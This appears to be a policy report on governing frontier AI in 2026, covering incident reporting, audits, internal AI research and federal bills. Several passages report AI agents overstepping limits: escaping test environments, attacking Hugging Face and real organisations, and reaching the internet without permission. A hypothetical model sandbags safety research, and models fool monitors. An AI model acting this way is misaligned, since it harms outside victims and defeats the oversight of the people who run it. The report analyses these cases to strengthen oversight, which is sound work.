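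When companies must report an incident to a short deadline, they get a warning out but explain the incident poorly. In July, Anthropic described its cases as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning that the main fault lay in the test setup rather than in the models' behaviour. By September it had changed its mind. It found that the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. OpenAI also changed its explanation of the Hugging Face case. It acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first treated the case mainly as a security problem and later blamed misaligned models.

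A good system would require two reports, because a company that had to give a full explanation within 72 hours would either guess or hire lawyers to write something vague. The first report, due within a day or two, would cover only what happened, who might be affected and whether it had stopped. The second, due some weeks later, would explain the cause.

The recipient of the first report should be able to check the facts, warn other possible victims and tell other developers what to look for. It could also get help to the victim. Covino and colleagues note that Hugging Face's defenders struggled because the safeguards on leading commercial models blocked their requests. The defenders used open models instead, and OpenAI gave them special access to its own models only afterwards. Covino and colleagues recommend making federal and state agencies better able to receive, verify and assess reports.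 California's emergency office can receive them, but the state's law gives it no power to inspect a developer.

### Why confidentiality affects honesty

A company that reports an incident may give evidence to people who want to sue it. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in.

Larkspur, the invented developer from earlier sections, has discovered a break-in that nobody else has noticed. If the news gets out, the company will lose $5 million in legal costs and business. If it stays silent, there is a 30% chance that the news gets out anyway, and it would then also pay California's maximum fine of $1 million. Preparing a report costs $200,000.

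| What Larkspur does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Stays silent | 30% × ($5 million + $1 million) = $1.8 million |
| Files a report that becomes public | $5 million + $0.2 million = $5.2 million |
| Files a confidential report | 30% × $5 million + $0.2 million = $1.7 million |

If its report would become public, Larkspur saves $3.4 million by hiding the incident, and the fine would have to exceed $12 million to change that. If the report stays confidential, reporting costs Larkspur slightly less than hiding the incident, even with the existing fine. That advantage disappears if the chance of getting caught falls below 20%. Confidentiality therefore works only with a real prospect of detection, which is one argument for outside auditors.

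Real companies have other motives, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their cases without a legal order. But the victim in OpenAI's case had already made the break-in public, and Google disclosed its case after a reporter asked questions.

American aviation has combined confidential and compulsory reporting for decades. Airlines must notify accident investigators immediately of a crash or certain serious incidents. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report lesser mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names before it shares a report, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. Crimes and accidents get no such protection. NASA publishes the lessons, so pilots at one airline can learn from a near miss at another. The channel for individuals transfers best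 to AI, since OpenAI's own staff saw trouble before its leaders did. Anonymity would be harder to keep in AI, because there are only a few frontier developers, while aviation has hundreds of thousands of workers. A report that an unreleased model had attacked a hosting platform would identify the company even without its name. AI reports would need legal limits on how officials and courts can use them, with an exception for concealment and recklessness.

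Too much secrecy would also keep developers from learning from each other's incidents. OpenAI's public announcement led Anthropic to start its search two days later, and Anthropic's announcement, which urged other developers to do the same, came a week before Meta's. If OpenAI had instead sent a confidential report to an office that filed it away, Anthropic might still not know about its four cases. The public AI Incident Database lists the Hugging Face case as number 1604, with 12 reports, but these come from company posts and the press, so the database can only spread what is already public. An agency that receives confidential reports should therefore be required to pass on the lessons quickly, without naming the company if necessary. In this case, it could have told every developer to check that its test environments were sealed.

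### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the chief executives of the leading developers met President Trump. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. As Duball describes it, they promised to:

1. adopt controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment;
2. give their oversight staff enough power to stop models hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
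3. have outsiders assess their work;
4. have an independent committee of the board review internal reports on the controls.

The White House announced an executive order on the same day, and the vice president spoke of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

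Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the commitment "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but said it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejects the approach. In remarks that Duball quotes, he argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks.

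The accord improves on the promises of 2023, which nobody had a way to monitor, by providing some monitoring through auditors and board committees. But a company that breaks its word faces no stated penalty. The Federal Trade Commission can act against firms that deceive consumers, and a company that advertised an audit it never had might be vulnerable. It is much less clear that breaking a promise made to the president would count as deceiving consumers.

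### The Super Intelligence Force

In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after the president's preferred term for AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

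Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. That gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force would commission the president's science advisers to study AI risks, and that it discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

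Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". They named no penalty, but the same administration had used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market in June, so companies have reason to take the warning seriously. The leaders also set no deadline, so a company can't tell what counts as late. Anthropic took three days to contact its victims after finding the first cases, and the government might consider that prompt or unacceptable.

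Michael is to build a system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. It could serve as the recipient that the state laws lack, because Clayton and Michael can call on the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon. But jailbreaks are so common that the system will need a way to pick out the serious ones, and intelligence officials are used to keeping what they learn to themselves. If they don't share the warnings, another Irregular client may repeat the previous client's mistake.

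### Deadlines without a standard

The accord originally had no dates. In December, after a meeting with the task force, the six companies agreed to the following, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| What each company is to do | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
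| Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum in-house standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The companies have to hire an auditor by the end of the year, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. None of these commitments requires the companies to publish the findings or give them to the government.

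An auditor could still test whether a lab's safeguards work. Since the break-in, OpenAI has promised to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and to pause work automatically if nobody resolves it, CyberScoop reported. An auditor could stage an escape without warning the team and time the alert. It could also try to reach the internet from a supposedly sealed test, a simple check that would have exposed the open connection at Irregular.

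Auditors would learn much less from reading a random sample of test records. Claude attacked real organisations in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first searched, so an auditor who read 1,000 of them at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding even one attack. A better method is to plant fake break-ins among the records and see how many the company's own search finds. Anthropic's first search missed a set of records that included the January case.

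Judging whether the controls are good enough is harder, because an auditor needs a standard to measure them against. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with published accounting rules, but the AI companies will each write their own minimum standards, which are due a month after the auditors are hired. Illinois's compulsory audits have a similar weakness, since they check a developer only against its own policies.

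The company also chooses the auditor and pays for the audit unless someone else does. This can limit the auditor's work, as it did in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the warning in May and most of the agents' attack on OpenAI's own network, which lasted until 19 July. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying".

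One advantage of the narrow scope was that the public got an outside report five weeks after OpenAI's announcement. The report showed that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic's later agreement with METR is broader: it runs for eight weeks, covers records from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information. Both sides must consent to an extension, though Anthropic says METR can have as long as it needs.

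Public companies pay their financial auditors too. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress made independent directors responsible for hiring auditors, stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and created a board to inspect their work. The accord's board committees could take on the hiring. But the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the committees' target date for meeting, so in companies without an existing committee, managers will probably choose who audits them. A similar rule on consulting would also matter, because few firms understand frontier models and some already work for the developers. Irregular, for example, could not credibly audit the safety of tests it had built. No public body inspects AI auditors, so a developer could meet the December deadline by hiring a lenient one.

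## Reporting on unreleased models and on AI research done by AI

Most duties in the frontier AI laws start when a company releases a model. By then the company may have used the model for months to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing figures about this earlier stage, although no law required them to.

### The circle

Kwon and Casper trace the problem to product law, which assumes that a company finishes a product before anyone uses it and that harm comes from customers' use. Neither assumption holds for a model that does research for its own developer, because the developer uses the model while still changing it, and the model's research shapes the products the company sells later.

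The first gap Kwon and Casper find in existing laws and bills is in scope. A federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, could be enforced only against systems a company had released. California's and New York's laws address internal use but rely on undefined words such as "extensively". The EU's AI Act can cover a system a company puts into service for its own use, but it exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper call the exemption narrow, but a developer whose model did nothing except AI research would have an obvious reason to claim it.

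Reports on unreleased models can also go out of date quickly. Released models change at known dates because customers want stable versions, but staff can retrain an internal model or connect it to other systems at any time. The summary that California receives every three months may describe a model that has since changed several times, and the law doesn't specify which changes require a new summary. The European code requires a new assessment after a "material" change, but the company decides which changes are material.

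The hardest gap to close is that a regulator needs facts to establish that a law applies, but can demand those facts only once the law applies. Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, trains a very large model and never sells it. California's duties depend on whether training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and only Larkspur's records show that. The state has no register of the developers its law covers. New York requires covered developers to register, but the register won't show which models they use internally. The federal bill would let officials request code, data and model weights, but they would already have to know which companies to ask.

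A law can avoid this circularity by basing the first reporting duty on something officials can see from outside the company. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have partly done this, because reports on large computing clusters would have shown who could train a large model. A state could also require every AI developer with revenue above $500 million to declare each quarter whether it has a model over the threshold. Larkspur would then have to answer yes or no, and an employee could expose a false answer.

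### Four kinds of information

A law that covers internal use may still not specify what a developer should report. Charnock and colleagues criticize both California's law and the European code for this, and propose questions in four categories. The table gives one question from each category, with answers invented for Larkspur.

| Category | Question | Larkspur's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do the models score on public tests of skills used in AI research? | 62%, up from 40% in the last report |
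| Usage | What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how? | 30%; an automated filter picks them |
| Safeguards | Has the company tested whether a model can consistently fool its monitors? | Yes; it fooled them in 4 of 50 attempts |
| Governance | Which uses are prohibited? | Changing its own weights; reading customer data unsupervised |

An official would probably learn the most from the usage answer. It means that no expert reads 70% of the changes to the process that produces Larkspur's next model, and the official could then ask what the filter lets through.

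Charnock and colleagues' definition covers any model that does sensitive work for its developer, even if customers can buy it too. Kwon and Casper's covers only models that nobody outside the developer can use. The broader definition is better for reporting, because a model on sale can also write its developer's code, and releasing it doesn't make that work more visible.

To keep the test scores current without constant testing, Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting them after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

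### How much research Claude leads

Anthropic's earlier figures measured output and staff opinion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company warned that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

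Staff surveys are a weak basis for claims about safety. In its February risk report, Anthropic used another staff survey to help argue that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since.

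In September, Anthropic introduced a measure that estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) puts "leads" in quotation marks, and the meaning of the figure depends heavily on how that word is defined. An employee who sets a goal and approves the result might be leading the work or just signing off on it.

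Anthropic's own models make the ratings, because people could not read everything the company's agents do. Anthropic has used Claude as a judge before. In one study, it took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked several Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, against 51% for the best model of the previous November.

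Mistakes by the raters probably do not explain the whole rise to 26%. If they wrongly credited Claude with 5% of the work that people led, the February figure would have been about 5% even if Claude had led nothing, but it was under 1%. This reasoning holds only if the same raters, with the same instructions, judged similar work in both months. A newer rating model, or a shift towards long sessions that are harder to classify, could have changed the figure by itself. An outsider could check by having people rate a random sample of work from both months without telling them which month it came from.

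A company could also deliberately understate or overstate the figure. It could have an employee approve each step and count the work as human-led to reassure regulators, or count ordinary AI assistance as AI-led work to impress investors.

### Watching agents and counting chips

Anthropic says its second measure concerns how well it can oversee its AI agents and intervene in what they do. The obvious statistic is coverage, the share of agents' actions that a person or a monitoring system reviews. But coverage is easy to inflate, since a monitor that reads every action has 100% coverage even if it catches only one harmful action in five. A better check is for an outsider to plant harmful actions and count how many the company stops, much like the planted break-ins that could test a company's search of its records.

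The third measure is how a company divides its computing power. A shift of computing power towards internal research can show that AI is taking over more of that research, and the number of chips used is harder to reinterpret than the word "leads".

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how such a disclosure could work. The company would log every job, convert hours on different chips into a common unit, and sort the jobs by purpose. It could publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. In the paper's made-up example, 64% of computing goes to research that makes models more capable, 19% to serving customers, 4% to other research and 4% to systems that watch for misuse. Another 7% is idle, and the last 2% serves customers whose data then goes into training.

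They worry most that a company could cheat by labelling capabilities research as something else or by running it on computers that its log does not cover. To detect mislabelling, they suggest publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from the "other research" category, picked at random in proportion to the computing they used. If a tenth of the category's computing were mislabelled, the chance of picking at least one mislabelled project would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If a fiftieth were mislabelled, the chance would be 45%. Somebody would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from the company's own description of it.

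Sampling does not cover outside computers, so an auditor would also need records from cloud providers. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, though they think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

They also want companies to report the figures in documents where lying carries a legal penalty. A company could start with the safety framework it publishes under California's law, where a false statement can bring a fine. False statements in financial disclosures would carry more serious liability.

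### Pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure and published the company's figures for it. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if *p* is always one half and 1.39 if *p* is always one quarter. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the "perplexity", which is 2 in the first case and 4 in the second. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that the model has not ruled out, so lower is better.

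A model's loss is attractive to a regulator mainly because the company knows it before the later stages of training and long before release. Kaplan writes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong the model will be after pretraining.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The company tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. From 2022 to early 2026, their loss on this sample fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

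Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from later stages of training. A regulator who watched only perplexity would have thought that little was happening in the years when AI learned to reason through long problems. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the curve's shape may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

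Kaplan's first objection to using loss as the basis for a limit is that it misses what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures he used, in which a higher capability score is better:

| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly the same loss while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

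His second objection is that a company can shift the number by changing how it trains a model or formats the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a highly capable model that does not use the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it is.

Third, a limit on loss would push developers to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds Anthropic's related worry that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

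These objections apply much more strongly to a limit than to disclosure. A company that only has to publish its loss gains little by distorting it and has no new reason to change how it trains. The published loss would still not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, so a regulator would also need capability scores.

Comparing companies is harder. Each tests its models on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their heights. CAISI or UK AISI could keep a secret collection of text and test every company's models on it. They would have to measure loss per character, because developers split text into tokens differently. They would also need access to the models before later training. Kaplan favours a set of measures that also covers a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic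 plans to share data with OpenAI and others.

### Evaluators inside the company

Nearly all the checks above depend on access to a developer's records. Anthropic plans to bring in embedded evaluators, independent testers from several organisations who would work inside the company. They would have access to systems and data "comparable to what internal risk assessment teams have", and would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the three above. They could notice something odd and ask for the records behind it, whereas an auditor who visits occasionally sees mostly what the company prepares.

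METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some idea of how far this access might go. METR examined non-public evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that an independent analysis published the same day had found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

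The 26% figure cannot fully explain that doubling. If Claude led 26% of a fixed amount of work and finished it instantly, while people did the rest at their old pace, the whole job would take 74% of the original time, making it only 1.35 times as fast. The rest of the speed-up must have come from elsewhere, such as AI help with work that people lead or more computing power.

Readers cannot examine most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to tell the public that it had seen redacted evidence and whether its findings relied on it. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert reader would have been especially valuable.

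Embedded evaluators would be far more useful to regulators if their contracts let them share the full evidence with a government agency in confidence. Without that right, the developer decides what officials can learn from the evaluators it invites, and it can end their access.

### What the developer does not know

Even an evaluator with full access sees only what the developer has recorded, and the developer may not know what its own models are doing. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model doing AI research could manipulate safety research or poison its successors' training data.

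Suppose Larkspur's internal model does poor work on safety research and hides it. It completes 60% of a set of coding tasks when staff describe them as work to make models more capable, but only 40% when they describe the same tasks as safety research. Staff who saw only the 40% figure would probably conclude that the tasks were hard.

Unless Larkspur compared the two figures, even an honest report to a regulator would omit the problem. None of the measures that companies published in 2026 would reveal it. Pretraining loss is measured too early, and sabotaged experiments count the same as good ones in a tally of AI-led research. If AI leads more research each month but does the safety part badly, safety work could fall behind while every measure looks good.

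The same possibility makes ratings by a company's own models less reassuring, because a rater could share a hidden fault with the model it rates. This is another reason to have people check a sample. Regulators could also ask developers to run the same tasks under different descriptions and report any difference in the results. This question would fit well in the safeguards category of Charnock and colleagues' list.

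### Secrets, attackers and rivals

The trade-secret objection is strongest for detailed accounts of how a company trains its models and weaker for totals. Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer could publish computing use as a normalised figure instead of a count of chip-hours. It could also tell regulators immediately how an internal model relates to the ones on sale, and tell the public after a short delay.

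Events in 2026 suggest that companies overestimate how much they need to hide. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss curve "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, suspected, without inside information, that Anthropic's redactions in the METR report included similar figures. If he was right, Anthropic published in December much the same kind of evidence it had withheld in November as too useful to rivals.

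Security is a better reason for secrecy about safeguards, because a misaligned model could use a description of its monitors as easily as a human attacker could. A regulator should get the details of the safeguards, and the public should learn only that an outsider tested them and how serious the faults were.

Rivalry is the hardest objection to answer, because officials most need to know about a shift of computing to automated research, and that news is also the most likely to alarm competitors. Keeping the figure confidential would reduce that risk, but rivals already assume that everyone is automating research, and they may imagine a faster pace than the real one. Publishing it can also set an example for rivals to follow. Anthropic released its loss curve within weeks of OpenAI's, and Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind".

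Charnock and colleagues concede that they cannot remove companies' further worry that officials or the public will dislike what they learn. Companies deserve no protection from that reaction, since the purpose of disclosure is to find practices that officials or the public would object to.

### From voluntary figures to a legal duty

A company that publishes these measures voluntarily can stop when a number becomes awkward, or change how it calculates the number without saying so. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework that would require firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported that the framework would let Washington see more of this work while Jay Clayton's task force shapes the government's relationship with developers.

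Mandatory reporting would help most by standardising definitions. If Anthropic counts the research that Claude leads and OpenAI counts the research that its models assist, nobody can tell which company has automated more. A regulator could require both to use the same definition and to recalculate old figures whenever the method changes. It would have to choose the definition carefully, because companies would have a reason to organise their work around it.

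## Congress, between overriding state laws and creating a federal regulator

In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI, without replacing state rules with federal ones. By December 2026 members of Congress had drafted three bills that would create a federal AI regulator and leave stronger state laws in force.

### From a moratorium to a trade

Under preemption, federal law replaces state law on the same matter. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium from the bill. There was no federal law on frontier models at the time, so the moratorium would have left them with almost no specific rules.

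President Trump tried again to override state AI laws in December 2025, without Congress, by signing an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with burdensome AI laws. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order, and New York and Illinois still passed theirs. Congress approved its annual defence bill the same month. The bill included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, but did not override state laws.

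In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft combined federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate model development. State attorneys general could request developers' confidential filings and help enforce the law. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argued that this state role would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure".

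Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far but "net-negative as written", because it overrode so much state law.

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the override in July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act. Under the bill, states could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and apply their general laws. They could not impose new requirements on developers for outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of this restriction.

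Senators were drafting a different compromise, which would override state laws but give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to a Reuters report cited by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By early December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and neither her new version nor the two rival bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

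### How much a patchwork would cost

Supporters of preemption argue that developers cannot follow fifty sets of rules. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor of the July bill, praised it for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte.

The paperwork burden is the weakest part of this argument. On the assumptions used earlier, the Commerce Department's abandoned reporting rule would have cost each company about $66,000 a year. If all fifty states required a separate report at that cost, the total would be $3.3 million a year, or 0.7% of revenue for the smallest company with full duties under the state laws. The states have also mostly copied each other, and CSIS sees signs of a wider consensus on publishing safety frameworks.

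Conflicting substantive rules would be a bigger problem. A developer usually releases one model for the whole country, so a state that banned models with certain abilities could in effect keep them out of the other 49. No state has done this yet, though the first version of New York's law would have barred some releases. A narrow federal law could stop one state from blocking a national release while letting each state demand more information.

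Defenders of state laws reply that the states acted because Congress did not. They can also argue that Congress has learned from the states, since the July bill takes most of its definition of catastrophic risk from California and its annual audit resembles the one in Illinois. When Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year freeze, which would have stopped states from trying further ideas, the first state transparency law had been in force for only five months.

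### Three bills

Two of the December proposals were new. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, circulated a draft of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of AI (SAFE AI) Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three bills would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

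The table below gives the FRONTIER Act's provisions as of July, and the SAFE AI Act's as its sponsors announced them in November.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must do | Publish safety frameworks and transparency reports; report incidents; hire an auditor every year | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Adopt safety frameworks; report incidents; disclose more |
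| Who checks | Auditors, and private verifiers licensed by the regulator | The regulator's evaluation programme | "An outside set of eyes" |
| How the government stops a model | Temporary emergency order | Refusal of approval | Emergency power over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" |

The July bill sorts developers by size, using their totals over the previous 36 months:

| Developer | Test | Added duties |
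|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Safety framework, annual audit, registration, reports on catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending | A licensed verifier |

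Adding spending to the test means it also covers young companies that have raised billions of dollars but sold little, which the states' $500 million revenue threshold could miss.

The bill also fills some of the gaps in California's law. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control are reportable incidents even if nobody gets hurt, so the break-in at Hugging Face would probably have qualified if the models involved were above the compute threshold. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with a "cyber weapon", so it can cover attacks that a criminal directs closely. Fines run to $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting a month could cost a developer $30 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

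However, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the regulator raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. The drafters evidently expected the threshold to become too strict as computing got cheaper. In 2026 the opposite happened, and most of that year's Claude models fell below 10²⁶. Under the July text, the regulator would have had to ask Congress to extend the law to such models.

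### Who should verify

The FRONTIER Act's most unusual feature is independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government would license to judge whether the largest developers keep risk acceptable. Trahan's office argues that such bodies are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, likes that the bill does not write detailed technical standards into law, because capabilities and best practices keep changing.

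The arrangement is stricter than the audits that companies promised the White House. A verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain its methods, and it gets access to unredacted records at any time. It loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to be unacceptable, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. It also loses its licence if its methods become obsolete. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

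A verifier that could lose its licence has a reason to be strict, but in such a small market it also has a reason to be lenient. If three verifiers shared five very large developers, losing one client could cost a verifier half its business or more. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a related objection to OpenAI's plan for federal rules, which also relies on private assessors. It argues that with roughly five frontier labs, a government-run assessment "could be faster and more independent" than an industry of assessors built from nothing.

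The standard the verifiers must apply is a harder problem. Under the July text, a developer has done enough when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, has a model that will bring society $10 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the model passes easily. Many people would want Larkspur to reduce the 1% chance first, particularly if its customers got the benefits and strangers bore the damage. How much risk the public should accept for a given benefit is a political question, but the bill leaves much of it to a private firm.

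### Licences and emergency orders

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed a similar measure in 2025. They wanted the Department of Energy to test the most powerful models before companies could sell them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

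When the regulator is slow, a licensing system keeps safe models waiting for approval, while an emergency power leaves dangerous models on the market until officials notice them. Staffing therefore matters a great deal. Kumar and Manning's moving threshold would pick out 14 to 16 new models a year. A regulator with one team that took a month per review would finish 12. If developers submitted 15, the queue would be three months long after a year, which is about the lead that the best American models have over the best Chinese open one. A second team would clear the queue.

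A licence could still be fairer than the secret review that developers face now if Congress required published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. The July FRONTIER Act shows what such protections could look like in an emergency power:

1. The commerce secretary can issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts a model's development, release or internal use. It lapses after 45 days.
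2. A final order needs a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and lapses after 90 days unless the secretary makes a fresh finding.
3. The order must state what the developer has to do to get it lifted.
4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. That clause might have stopped the government from using export controls against Claude Mythos and Claude Fable in June, though officials could have argued they had a different ground, such as keeping technology from foreign adversaries.

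### Evaluators inside the companies

The United States could also station government evaluators inside AI developers, as it already does with inspectors at nuclear plants. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff called "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" one of the most promising ideas and wanted a law to require them everywhere. According to its full title, the SAFE AI Act would provide for federal evaluations. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy describes the outside check only in general terms.

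Who employs the evaluators matters a lot. Unlike the evaluators Anthropic has invited, a government employee with a legal right of entry could pass the full evidence to the regulator, and the company could not end the arrangement. Such an evaluator might also have heard about the OpenAI agent that reached the internet without permission in May, weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

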